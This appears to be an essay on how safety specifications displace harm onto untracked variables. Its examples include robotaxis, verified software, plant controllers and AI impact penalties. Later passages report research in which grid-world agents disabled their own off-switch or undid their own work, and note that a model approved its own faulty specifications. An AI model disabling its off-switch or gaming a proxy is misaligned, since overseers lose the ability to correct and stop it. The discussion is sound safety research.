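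According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to developers on 8 July 2026 that it had found a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, which it called a "functional insufficiency". The extracts in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, published by NHTSA, describe cars that blocked ambulances, but also cars that drove straight into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Driving into an emergency scene is not displaced harm, because no safety limit caused it and a specification for safe driving should already forbid it.

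The same applies to the most serious restriction so far. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo says the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it has restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it reviews its performance. These cars needed to be more cautious, unlike those in the power cut, which were too cautious.

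Later that month, heavy rain flooded San Francisco's streets and several Waymo cars stalled in traffic (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026). The water was up to three feet deep in places, so stopping may have been the right decision. But where a car stops still matters, because other drivers can still turn off if it waits before the last side street before the water.

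Officials have proposed several ways to make companies take account of blocked streets. San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan has been preparing a fee for self-driving cars that impede an emergency response. The fee would work like the groundwater charge in the plant example. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, reports on proposed federal standards against blocking emergency workers and backing up junctions, which would add those harms to the list of limits. SFMTA wants emergency plans that grow with the fleet and are tested jointly with the city. Waymo says it has adjusted its driving software, trained more hotline staff and begun to sort urgent requests from routine ones.

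### Do fewer crashes outweigh the blocked streets?

Waymo's data indicate that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that reports this record along with disruption to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

In the most detailed published study, Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities (Kusano et al., 2025). Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less common. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common, and those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were each 82% less common. The 85% figure is quite uncertain because serious crashes are rare, and the comparison is difficult because human drivers leave many minor crashes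 unreported. The data also predate most of the fleet's freeway driving. Even so, reductions this large are unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

On this evidence, the fleet has probably prevented much more injury than its recorded stops have caused. The records include a 40-minute ambulance delay but do not show that it harmed the patient. They also come from an exceptional day, whereas the cars prevent crashes on ordinary days.

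Crash statistics don't count a patient who dies because a stopped driverless car blocks an ambulance, so they would look just as good if such deaths were common. To measure the cars' full effect, San Francisco would need to link records of stopped cars to ambulance journeys and patient outcomes. It can't do this at present because Waymo treats the location and duration of its stops as confidential.

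Crash rates compare a robotaxi with a human driver, whereas the test for displaced harm compares it with the same robotaxi without a particular safety rule. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers and still have a confirmation check that does more harm than good during a power cut. The check may therefore need changing even when good crash figures are a reason to keep the fleet.

### When a lower average hides a transfer of risk

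Total harm can also fall while harm to some people rises. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen object to the common view that a self-driving car is safe enough if it causes less harm overall than a human driver, partly because that standard would let a company transfer risk to vulnerable groups such as pedestrians.

Suppose 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 70 in cars and 30 on foot. Self-driving cars then reduce deaths in cars to 20 but raise pedestrian deaths to 40. Total deaths fall by 40%, but pedestrians face a third more risk. They may never have ridden in a self-driving car or agreed to share the road with one.

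A safety limit could shift harm from one group to another. If a specification strictly limits collisions between vehicles but tracks cyclists poorly, a car might meet the limit by swerving towards the cycle lane. The extra risk to cyclists would be displaced harm, and it would not show up in the total number of injuries if injuries to motorists fell by more than injuries to cyclists rose.

Defenders of the overall standard can reply that delay also leads to deaths. In the example, keeping human drivers would save 10 pedestrians, but 50 more people in cars would die. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, RAND Corporation, 2017) makes a similar case by modelling the deaths that might result from waiting until self-driving cars are nearly perfect. In most of its scenarios, introducing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers saves more lives than waiting, partly because the cars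 keep improving once they are in use.

Another reply is that the transfer has not happened, at least among the groups that researchers have counted. In the comparison by Kusano and colleagues, pedestrians benefited about as much as anyone. This seems to answer the simplest version of the worry well. But anyone who gives this reply accepts the principle behind Koopman and Widen's argument, because they are checking the effect on each group instead of relying on the total.

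The remaining disagreement is about which groups to count. The incidents of 2026 mostly put firefighters, ambulance patients and road workers at risk. A table that divides crashes into pedestrian, cyclist and motorcyclist crashes does not show these groups separately. They are small, so even a large increase in their risk would barely change the average. It would be reasonable to ask a company to report on them before it expands, even if no one has shown that its fleet does harm overall.

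### Faults at the edges of verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three software systems that let several computers store data or agree on a sequence of operations. The systems were Verdi, Chapar and IronFleet, whose weak specification came up earlier. Their developers had proved that the core protocols were correct.

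Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by testing and reading the code. Some crashed servers, gave users wrong results or lost data. None was in the protocols the developers had verified. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

In one case, an unusually large network message could crash a server. The protocol had been proven correct on the assumption that the connecting code would deliver messages correctly. In another, the program could mistake an error in reading its saved data for having no saved data, and so lose information after a restart. Most of the bugs were at the boundary between verified and unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing tool that focuses on this boundary, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

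These faults show what a proof omits, but there is no sign that the proof caused them. Without a proof, the connecting code would presumably have had the same bugs, and the protocols might have had bugs too. To show that the proof displaced harm, we would need evidence that the developers tested the connecting code less because they were busy with the proof, or trusted the whole system too much once they had it. Either is possible, but Fonseca and colleagues did not test for it.

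### Time, memory and energy

As with the Dafny programs, a specification can fix a program's output without limiting its running time. Two sorting programs can both provably put a list in order but differ in speed. To sort a million items, a good method needs about 20 million comparisons, while a simple one that compares items pair by pair may need 500 billion. At a billion comparisons per second, the good method takes 0.02 seconds, while the simple one takes more than eight minutes and uses far more energy.

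Some proofs mention time, but only loosely. IronFleet proves that, under certain assumptions about the network, a client who keeps sending a request will eventually receive a reply, but it sets no limit on how long the reply can take.

Developers can track time more strictly. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* cites microkernels, the small programs at the centre of some operating systems, for which engineers have established firm upper limits on running time. Such a limit requires a model of the processor as well as the program, because the same instruction can take longer on one chip than on another.

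Researchers have also measured how much slower verified software can be. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, with a proof that the translation preserves the code's meaning. Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, compared it with GCC, a widely used unverified compiler. On a small set of test programs, CompCert's output was on average 7% slower than GCC's at GCC's first level of optimisation and 12% slower at its second. IronFleet's verified system for keeping copies of data consistent had a peak throughput within a factor of 2.4 of an unverified rival's.

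The need for proof probably explains some of this gap. Each optimisation in CompCert needs its own proof, or a verified check on its result, so adding one takes much more work. Any extra running time that results would be displaced harm. But GCC also had many more developers and years of work behind it. Separating these causes would require comparing CompCert with a version the same team had built without proofs, and no such version exists.

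CompCert's guarantee may well be worth a 12% slowdown in the compiled code, and most people would gladly accept that trade for the software in an aircraft. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found bugs in every compiler they tested, including some in the unproven parts of CompCert. But after about six years of processor time, they had found no case in which the verified part of CompCert translated a program wrongly.

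### Security below the level of the model

A security proof may show that one program can never read another's data, assuming the processor behaves exactly as its manual describes. But real processors also vary in how long they take and how much power they draw, and they keep traces of recent work in temporary storage. An observer can sometimes infer secrets from these effects without breaking any rule in the model.

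In 2018, researchers disclosed two families of such weaknesses, Spectre and Meltdown, in a large share of the world's processors. Software that correctly kept programs' data separate could still leak that data through the hardware. A proof that ignored these leaks remained valid for the idealised processor. This is again an omission, because the hardware had the weaknesses whether or not anyone had verified the software.

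The repairs are a better example of displaced harm. Software updates limited the leaks by giving processors extra work or disabling some of their shortcuts, which noticeably slowed certain tasks and used more electricity. Engineers could run the same machine with the protection on and off, which is almost exactly the comparison that the test for displaced harm requires. However, the updates themselves did not come with a formal proof.

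An attacker, rather than the verified system, can also shift harm. If a proof closes the easiest way into a system, a determined attacker will look for weaknesses in the hardware, the connecting code or the staff. Not all of the harm necessarily moves, just as policing a crime hot spot does not necessarily push all of its crime elsewhere.

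## Can the missing variables be found and added to the specification?

If a limit on one quantity pushes harm onto another, the natural fix is to limit the other quantity too. For the plant on the river, adding a limit on groundwater cut the total cost from £100 to £50. But somebody has to notice the harm to groundwater first, and then keep looking in case the plant finds another cheap substitute.

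### Asking what people could lose

The aviation, defence and car industries widely use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for working out how a system could cause losses even if none of its parts breaks. Leveson (2026), who developed STPA, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most losses involving software now come from faulty requirements, where the software does exactly what its developers intended but that behaviour is unsafe. Displaced harm has much the same origin, because the system meets a specification that leaves out the quantity being harmed.

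An STPA of the plant would have four steps:

1. The people with a stake in the plant name the losses they want to prevent, such as dry wells.
2. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what information comes back to them.
3. They look for control actions that could lead to a loss, such as running the well pumps while the water table is low.
4. They work out how each of those actions could come about. Here, the controller receives no reading of the water table, so it has no reason to stop.

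*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) lists flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the problems that STPA can help people anticipate. The method's weak point is its first step, because the analysis covers only the losses that someone has named. The STPA handbook, as quoted by the Eclipse Foundation, says a loss can involve anything of value to stakeholders, and it counts environmental pollution as a loss. Analysts can therefore include harm to groundwater, but only if they think of it.

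*From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, accepts that the method can't force analysts to be exhaustive. Listing losses at the start lets other people see what is missing and object. The diagram also shows the well pump among the equipment the controller operates, so analysts who left out the groundwater may still find it by asking what else the pump affects.

A 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, illustrates what such questions might uncover. While workers were restarting a reactor, unexpected chemical reactions produced gas. A protection system then closed the path to the flare, which burns off waste gas, because liquid must not enter it. This kept the liquid out but also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. Leveson points out that the protective equipment worked as designed. The trapped gas looks like displaced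 harm, since closing the path to keep liquid out added to the pressure, although the reactor might have exploded anyway.

Leveson also describes a comparison between STPA and HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from normal operation. A HAZOP team analysed part of a fertiliser plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions, but missed the need to shut off a gas supply valve in certain conditions. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team then analysed the same design without knowing about the fire. Both teams found faults such as blocked valves, and their results differed mainly on what the HAZOP team had not adequately considered. This is encouraging, but the comparison tested how well the methods find hidden causes of a fire, which everyone already agreed was a loss. Displaced harm often involves a loss that nobody has listed.

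### Following the water and the heat

Environmental scientists often start from materials instead. The international standards body ISO (2006) defines life-cycle assessment as compiling and evaluating a product's inputs, outputs and potential environmental impacts throughout its life, from extracting raw materials to final disposal. Its four phases are setting the goal and scope, making an inventory, assessing the impacts and interpreting the results.

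One purpose of life cycle assessment is to avoid burden shifting, which ESA's *Life cycle assessment* (2012) describes as reducing impacts at one stage of the life cycle while causing larger increases elsewhere. The plant's pumping fits this description because it prevents £80 of damage and causes £90. A substitute that caused only £40 of damage would not fit, but the £40 would still be displaced harm.

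Guidance from the Danish EPA (2004) says that an assessment should include, as far as possible, the processes that a decision will affect, including when one product replaces another. This is close to the test for displaced harm. An assessment of the river limit would have to include the wells and the electricity for the pumps, but could leave out the car park lighting, which the limit doesn't affect. Analysts would still need to know which processes the limit affects. They would also need to go beyond environmental impacts to include losses such as the time drivers spend stuck behind a cautious car.

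A balance of inputs and outputs can reveal a process that nobody suspected. Whatever enters the plant must either leave it or stay inside, so

inputs = outputs + increase in storage.

Suppose the plant takes 300 cubic metres of water a day from the mains, sends 250 to the sewer and ships 50 in its products, so the figures balance. After the river limit comes into force, an inspector also measures 1,000 cubic metres a day leaving the cooling equipment as vapour. The outputs now total 1,300 cubic metres a day and the amount in storage hasn't changed, so 1,000 must be entering from an unlisted source. The inspector follows the pipes and finds the wells.

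If nobody measures the vapour either, the recorded water inputs and outputs still agree at 300, so the water balance reveals nothing, but a heat balance can help. The plant has not cut its output, so it still makes 10 units of waste heat. None of that heat goes to the river, so all 10 units must be leaving by another route. Asking where the tracked quantity went is often worthwhile. For example, the sulphur that a scrubber removes from exhaust gas has to end up in the plant's waste.

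A balance does not measure the harm a flow does. Someone who understands the aquifer has to work out that pumping costs its users £9 a unit. Balances are also less useful for harms that do not involve a physical flow. There is no balance for a loss of privacy, for example, though balances can cover some delays. Subtracting the cars that leave a street from the cars that enter it gives the length of the queue, and adding up the queue minute by minute gives the time lost.

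### Asking the people affected

People who deal with a system every day may know about harms that its designers missed. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who can receive welfare benefits. They asked city staff, civil society groups and staff of the municipal ombudsman to add what was missing from a map of the system, then used the results in a hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

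This revealed potential hazards that the register alone did not. For example, the register stresses that a caseworker always makes the final decision, but a participant from a civil society group pointed out that it can't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time and may have to justify in writing any departure from the software's recommendation. If so, the written justification, though meant to prevent bad decisions, would discourage caseworkers from correcting the software's mistakes, and applicants would bear the harm.

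The study had only eight participants, none of whom took part as a benefit applicant. Its hazards are possibilities the researchers worked out, not harms they observed. The ombudsman's staff, who hear residents' complaints, added the least to the maps, and one of them called the systems view "a completely different way of thinking". It may work better to first collect people's own accounts of what happened to them and then have the analysts turn these into variables.

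### Searching for behaviour that the specification permits

AI tools could search for outcomes that a specification allows but people would not want. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to criticise proposed specifications and to generate cases where two of them differ. Ammann wants auditing tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

For the plant, such a tool could search for the most profitable plan that keeps heat out of the river. It would return a plan to pump groundwater. If people objected, they could add a limit on groundwater and run the search again to find the next most profitable plan. This finds substitutes before they do any harm, including ones the plant would turn to only once its first choice was ruled out.

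The search covers only what the world model contains. If that model includes the pump but not the aquifer, the tool will still propose pumping, but its results will show no harm to the aquifer. A language model might suggest that pumping affects an aquifer, because its training text describes many similar cases. But language models also miss gaps, as GPT-5.3-Codex did when it approved some of its own faulty specifications. Ammann describes the auditing tools as capabilities the British programme would like to see, so it is too early to say how many untracked harms they would find.

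### Why a monitor may raise no alarm

Any search before deployment will probably miss something, so developers also want to watch the system while it runs. The usual tool is a runtime monitor, which brings in a backup system if observations stop fitting the world model.

A monitor that compares measurements with a model's predictions can't flag a change in a quantity that nobody measures. If it tracks only the river's temperature, the readings can match the predictions every day while the neighbours' wells run dry.

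Putting a gauge in the wells may not be enough to detect the harm. The monitor raises an alarm only when measurements differ from the world model's predictions, so it stays silent if the model correctly predicts that pumping will lower the water table by three metres. The monitor would also need a threshold for the water table, which amounts to adding a clause to the specification.

A lack of temperature sensors also contributed to the explosion at Moerdijk, because hotspots formed in the reactor without being detected. Learned world models can create a similar gap. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) explains that two situations can look the same for predicting reward but differ in a variable that matters for safety. A model that keeps only what the task requires may discard that variable, and a monitor that relies on the model then can't check it.

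Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. If the specification has not changed, the plant's controller will pass again. An expiry date is much more useful if the people renewing the approval must also check what has happened to the neighbours.

### Comparing the plant with somewhere else

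To detect harm that the model does not flag, researchers can compare conditions before and after the limit, and do the same at a similar site where no limit applies. Suppose the water in a village well near the plant was 20 metres below the surface before the river limit and 26 metres below it a year later. In a village with similar weather but a separate aquifer, the depth went from 18 to 21 metres, because the year was dry. The estimated effect of the limit is

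(26 − 20) − (21 − 18) = 3 metres.

The estimated effect of the limit would have been the full 6 metres if based only on the village near the plant, and 5 metres if based only on the two depths after the limit.

This calculation assumes that, without the limit, the water would have fallen equally in both places. It also requires measurements taken while the plant was running but before the limit took effect. If the limit was already in force when the plant opened, the comparison would show the effect of the plant, and researchers would need a similar plant without a limit to isolate the limit's effect.

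The control site must not receive any of the displaced harm. In the American pollution studies, for example, companies probably moved some production to their unregulated plants. If water pollution rose there too, using those plants as controls would understate the increase at the regulated ones.

An operator with many sites could run a better test. For example, the owner of a thousand data centres could cap electricity use at 500 of them, chosen at random, and compare water use, noise, local complaints and hospital admissions between the two groups before extending the cap. This can reveal harms that nobody predicted, but only in quantities that someone records. It can also produce false alarms. Anyone who checks 100 unaffected quantities at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five apparent effects by chance, so a surprising result needs a second test.

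Complaints are an easy way to learn about harms that no instrument measures, provided somebody looks for patterns. De Troya and colleagues suspect that the Dutch city handles complaints about its welfare software one by one. If so, a hundred people could report the same error without anyone connecting their complaints.

### How many limits are enough?

Suppose these methods work and the regulator finds out about the groundwater. The plant may also be able to remove heat with a chemical coolant, which costs it £3 a unit and does £4 of damage to other people when the plant disposes of it. Pumping still costs the plant £1 a unit, and cutting output costs £5.

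| What the specification limits | What the controller does | Cost to the plant | Damage to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Releases the heat | £0 | £80 | £80 |
| River heat | Pumps groundwater | £10 | £90 | £100 |
| River heat and groundwater | Uses coolant | £30 | £40 | £70 |
| River heat, groundwater and coolant | Cuts output | £50 | £0 | £50 |

Each limit removes the controller's cheapest remaining option, so the plant's own costs rise every time. The total rises at first and then falls. If the coolant had done £9 of damage a unit, adding groundwater to the specification would have raised the total again, from £100 to £120.

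If the regulator had limited coolant before groundwater, nothing would have changed, because the plant was not using coolant. For the same reason, a balance or a before-and-after comparison can't reveal the coolant while the plant is still pumping. Someone has to ask what the plant would do if it couldn't pump. A charge on groundwater has the same problem. At just over £4 a unit, it would have made the plant cut output, but now it makes the plant switch to coolant.

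To find out when the shifting stops, let *a* again be the system's cost of real abatement, and let *gᵢ* be its cost of using substitute *i*. The controller chooses the cheapest option that the specification permits. It therefore chooses abatement when

a < gᵢ for every substitute i that the specification does not limit.

If the specification limits only the river and groundwater, coolant remains as a substitute at £3. Abatement costs £5, so the system still shifts harm instead of reducing it. If the specification also limits coolant, no remaining substitute is cheaper than abatement.

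The specification only has to cover the substitutes that are cheaper than abatement, not everything that people value, and engineers can shorten the list of substitutes by making abatement cheaper. Suppose they redesign the plant so that it can avoid heat for £2.50 a unit. With limits on the river and groundwater alone, the controller would choose the new process over coolant, at a total cost of £25, even if nobody knew that the coolant existed.

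Even a good search can easily miss something when the list is long. Suppose ten substitutes are cheaper than abatement, and a search has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and a single missed substitute may be enough for the controller to avoid abatement entirely. The list also grows as systems become more capable, because elaborate schemes become cheaper to carry out. A scheme that would cost an engineering department £20 a unit in staff time might cost an AI agent £2. Because of difficulties like these, some researchers have proposed penalising changes to the world in general instead of listing the ones that matter.

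Limits can also conflict. If the plant supplies a hospital and must maintain its output, limits on river heat, groundwater and coolant leave the controller with no permitted action. Whoever writes the specification then has to decide how much of one harm to accept in order to avoid another.

### Can a specification be good enough?

Some critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate specification even for known harms. Much of their criticism concerns *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which proposes building powerful AI systems that provably satisfy requirements set by people.

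Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that dividing the task into a world model, a specification and a verifier only moves the problem, because developers must still show that the model matches reality. Reality is also partly unknown. For example, biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so they could not prove that a new DNA sequence is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers asked directly which threats worry them and why those threats would or would not be a problem.

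Andrew Dickson, another critic, makes a similar point about the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. But Dickson cites an estimate that software has accounted for only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions, and the proof did not cover the rest.

Both critics mainly doubt that a proof can protect the tracked variables in the real world. Even if it can, the system could still push harm onto variables the specification does not track. The replies from Ammann and Omohundro therefore need to be assessed separately, since a good answer to the critics may do little about that harm.

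Ammann replies that a specification can rule out certain states and err on the side of caution without capturing everything people want. For example, it could reject a virus unless a model showed that none of the virus's proteins could let it into a human cell. Under Omohundro's even simpler rule, a DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board.

These are good answers to the objection that nobody can simulate a whole human body, but such rules may well increase displaced harm. Ammann acknowledges that the cautious test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Patients who needed them would go without, a harm that the specification does not track, and a more cautious test would affect more patients. The test may still be justified, given the damage that an engineered virus could do. A machine that can only accept or refuse orders also has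 far fewer ways to displace harm than a controller that can choose between pumps, chemicals and suppliers.

Ammann also suggests specifying a system's performance separately from its safety, which could help. For instance, a requirement to complete approved orders within a week would protect researchers from a machine that stayed safe by doing very little.

**People can audit an explicit specification.** Ammann argues that different people can read a formal specification and object to it, but that it is harder to tell how written principles affect a model trained on them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that regulators and the public could challenge a developer's assumptions, as they can in other safety-critical industries.

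This reply is the most useful one for displaced harm. An auditor who sees that the specification tracks only heat in the river can ask about everything else the plant uses. But a missing clause is harder to spot than a wrong one, and auditors need details to spot it. The Dutch register recorded that the city had carried out two risk assessments, but not who took part or what the assessments found. De Troya and colleagues obtained one of them, in which the answer about error rates was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached".

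Ammann's broadest reply is that any strategy for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and that most need some account of what people want. This is fair, and it applies to Hatfield-Dodds's alternative too. A team listing threats to the river could overlook the aquifer as easily as a team writing a specification.

However, the consequences of the gap differ between approaches. A strict limit gives the controller a new incentive to use a substitute, and people may stop looking for problems once the system has a certificate. Ordinary testing provides less assurance about the river, but people who rely on it may stay more alert to dry wells.

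Omohundro also argues that if a system really has a safety property, a formal proof of it exists. Even if that is right, nobody can look for the proof until someone has named the property. Proving that a program does what its owner wants is a limited task, but proving that it harms nothing else would first require describing everything else it could affect.

In a discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro suggests that hardware with proven properties could enforce contracts between several parties and account for externalities, which are harms to people outside a deal. Such a contract could charge the plant for every unit of groundwater and apply the same terms to its rivals, so that production would not move to another river. This would improve on a limit for one plant, but somebody would still have to think of including groundwater in the contract.

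### Who decides what to track?

Choosing the variables also means choosing whose losses count. Ammann's programme aims to find ways for diverse groups to deliberate over acceptable risks, and bargaining methods that combine their preferences. It also covers how to make sure people actively reduce the downsides of AI-driven research instead of leaving them "as externalities".

The people with the most influence over a specification may have good reasons to keep it short. Once the river limit is in force, tracking groundwater and coolant as well would raise the plant's costs from £10 to £50 and save groundwater users £90. The owner would lose £40, but if there are 900 groundwater users, each would save only 10p. Few of them will come to a meeting about it, and fish and future residents have no way to take part.

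The choice of participants also affects what they find. In the Dutch study, civil society groups added ways for residents to complain, while city staff added the political bodies that oversee the software. De Troya and colleagues regard the choice of what to include as political. A regulator could reduce the owner's influence by paying independent analysts to search for missing variables and inviting people who live near the plant to add to the list.

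### What upkeep costs

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that, with some approaches, developers could verify each new system with little extra work once good specifications and scalable methods exist. This seems plausible for the proofs, but the list of substitutes needs more regular review because prices, technology and local conditions change.

The Moerdijk explosion shows what can happen when nobody rechecks an old assumption. Scientists had shown that the reactor's catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid workers used to warm it. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests, even though the change had led to similar incidents at other Shell sites. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind a safety analysis and watching for changes that would undermine them.

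One such assumption for the plant is that every substitute outside the specification costs more than £5 a unit. Suppose a different coolant costs £7 when the regulator draws up the list, and its price later falls to £4. The plant will switch to it, although nobody has changed the specification and the proof is still correct. Checking prices once a year would catch this with little effort. Someone also has to maintain the verification software, and Ammann lists the upkeep of the programme's open-source tools among its open questions.

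These costs limit how many variables are worth tracking. Limiting the first coolant reduces the total from £70 to £50. If metering the coolant and verifying the controller again cost more than £20, it would be better to leave the coolant untracked and accept the £40 of damage.

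## Can a penalty on change protect what nobody listed?

An impact penalty discourages a system from changing the world relative to a baseline, without requiring a list of the changes that matter. For the plant on the river, such a penalty might deter pumping even if nobody had thought to limit groundwater use.

A result from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explains the appeal. In their model, a system that maximises a proxy drives the unmentioned attributes to their floors. Their Proposition 2 covers a system that keeps those attributes at their starting values instead. Write s_J for the attributes the designer mentions, s_K for the others, and s_K⁰ for the values at which the others start. The designer sets the proxy to

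Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁰),

which is people's real utility with the unmentioned attributes frozen. As long as the system keeps s_K at s_K⁰, the proxy equals the real utility, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for people.

In the content recommender example, ad revenue and engagement quality start at 2, and diversity and well-being start at 5. An unrestricted system ends with a utility of 14.1. If diversity and well-being must stay at 5, they use 50 of the 100 units of budget. The system can then raise the other two attributes only to 5 each, which gives a utility of 20, the best possible.

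Freezing also preserves a bad starting point. If ad revenue and engagement quality start at 7 and the others at 1, the budget is already used up and utility stays at 16. Proposition 5 in the same paper addresses this by letting people change the proxy in rounds. In each round, they unfreeze only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, meaning those where a little more budget would raise utility the most and the least. The first round trades ad revenue for well-being until both reach 5, the second does the same for engagement quality and diversity, and utility rises to 20. Under certain assumptions about the shapes of U and C, this process always converges to an optimum. But people can only run it if they know how sensitive every attribute is, which requires a complete list of attributes.

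Even holding the unlisted quantities fixed requires knowing what they are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes". Impact penalties are meant to approximate holding them fixed by using a general measure of change.

### Two ways to measure change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the system a total reward at each step of

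r − β × d(s, s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Because this is a charge and not a ban, a large enough reward can justify a change. A robot that makes omelettes can still break eggs, but a robot that only has to cross a room gains too little from a shortcut to justify breaking a vase.

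One simple choice for d is whether the system can still get back to the baseline. The trouble is that breaking one vase then costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how many states the system has put out of reach:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′, z) − R(s, z), 0).

The sum runs over every state z, and |S| is the number of states. R(s, z) measures how easily the system can get from s to z. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the system can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

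Suppose an aquifer can be full, half full or empty, and never refills. From full, all three states are reachable. Draining it to half makes one of the three unreachable, so d is 1/3. Emptying it makes two unreachable, so d is 2/3. Suppose also that the system gains 20 from draining the first half and another 10 from draining the second, and loses βd once at the end as a penalty. With β at 45, it scores 20 − 15 = 5 if it stops at half and 30 − 30 = 0 if it empties the aquifer, so it stops at half. Under the simpler measure, the penalty is β in both cases. Emptying the aquifer then scores 10 more than stopping at half for any value of β, so the system either leaves the aquifer full or empties it.

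Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures change by what the system could still achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the reward for taking action a in state s as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here R is the reward for the task, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Each i is an auxiliary goal, which the designers can generate at random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the system could collect for goal i if it took action a first. The fraction therefore measures how much the action changes the system's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, relative to its ability if it did nothing.

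A penalty based on random goals can protect things nobody listed because many goals depend on the same things. An empty aquifer is bad for irrigation, bottling water and cooling, so a penalty based on any one of these partly protects the others. The formula counts increases in the system's ability to pursue the goals as well as decreases. Otherwise the system could disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying on makes it better able to pursue almost any goal.

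### Changed compared with what?

The baseline matters as much as the measure, because each of the usual choices can reward bad behaviour.

| Baseline | What the system compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when it was switched on | It prevents changes that other people or nature would have caused |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the system had never acted | It undoes its own good work to get back to the baseline |
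| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the system had skipped its last action | It ignores delayed effects, and any harm that pausing would also cause |

Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds to show the first two problems. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry diner. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. With the inaction baseline, in which the vase breaks, agents under most versions of the penalty collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

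The stepwise baseline avoided both problems. To catch delayed effects, the researchers simulated both versions of the world with no further action and compared the results. They chose β separately for each world, using a hidden score that already counted the side effect. Designers could not tune a penalty this way for a side effect they don't know about.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP against five side effects, also in grid worlds:

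| Side effect to avoid | AUP | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Avoids it | Avoids it | Causes it |
| Bumping into a person | Avoids it | Avoids it | Causes it |
| Disabling its own off-switch | Avoids it | Causes it | Causes it |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Avoids it | Causes it | Avoids it |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |

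AUP's advantage probably comes from using a stepwise baseline and from penalizing increases as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same two design choices. The successful AUP agent also had a perfect model of its small world and compared outcomes up to nine steps ahead. A version that learned without such a model disabled its off-switch.

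A real plant makes "doing nothing" harder to define. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing for a moment causes a crash. Spilling coffee over the seats then incurs no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. At the plant, doing nothing could mean shutting down or leaving every valve as it is. If it means leaving the valves alone, a running pump keeps running, and a penalty on every change would also apply when the controller switches it off.

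Baselines also work poorly when many systems share a resource. If a hundred plants draw on one aquifer and any ninety of them would empty it, it ends up empty whether or not any one plant pumps. Each controller can correctly calculate that its own pumping makes no difference to the final state.

### Side effects in a larger game

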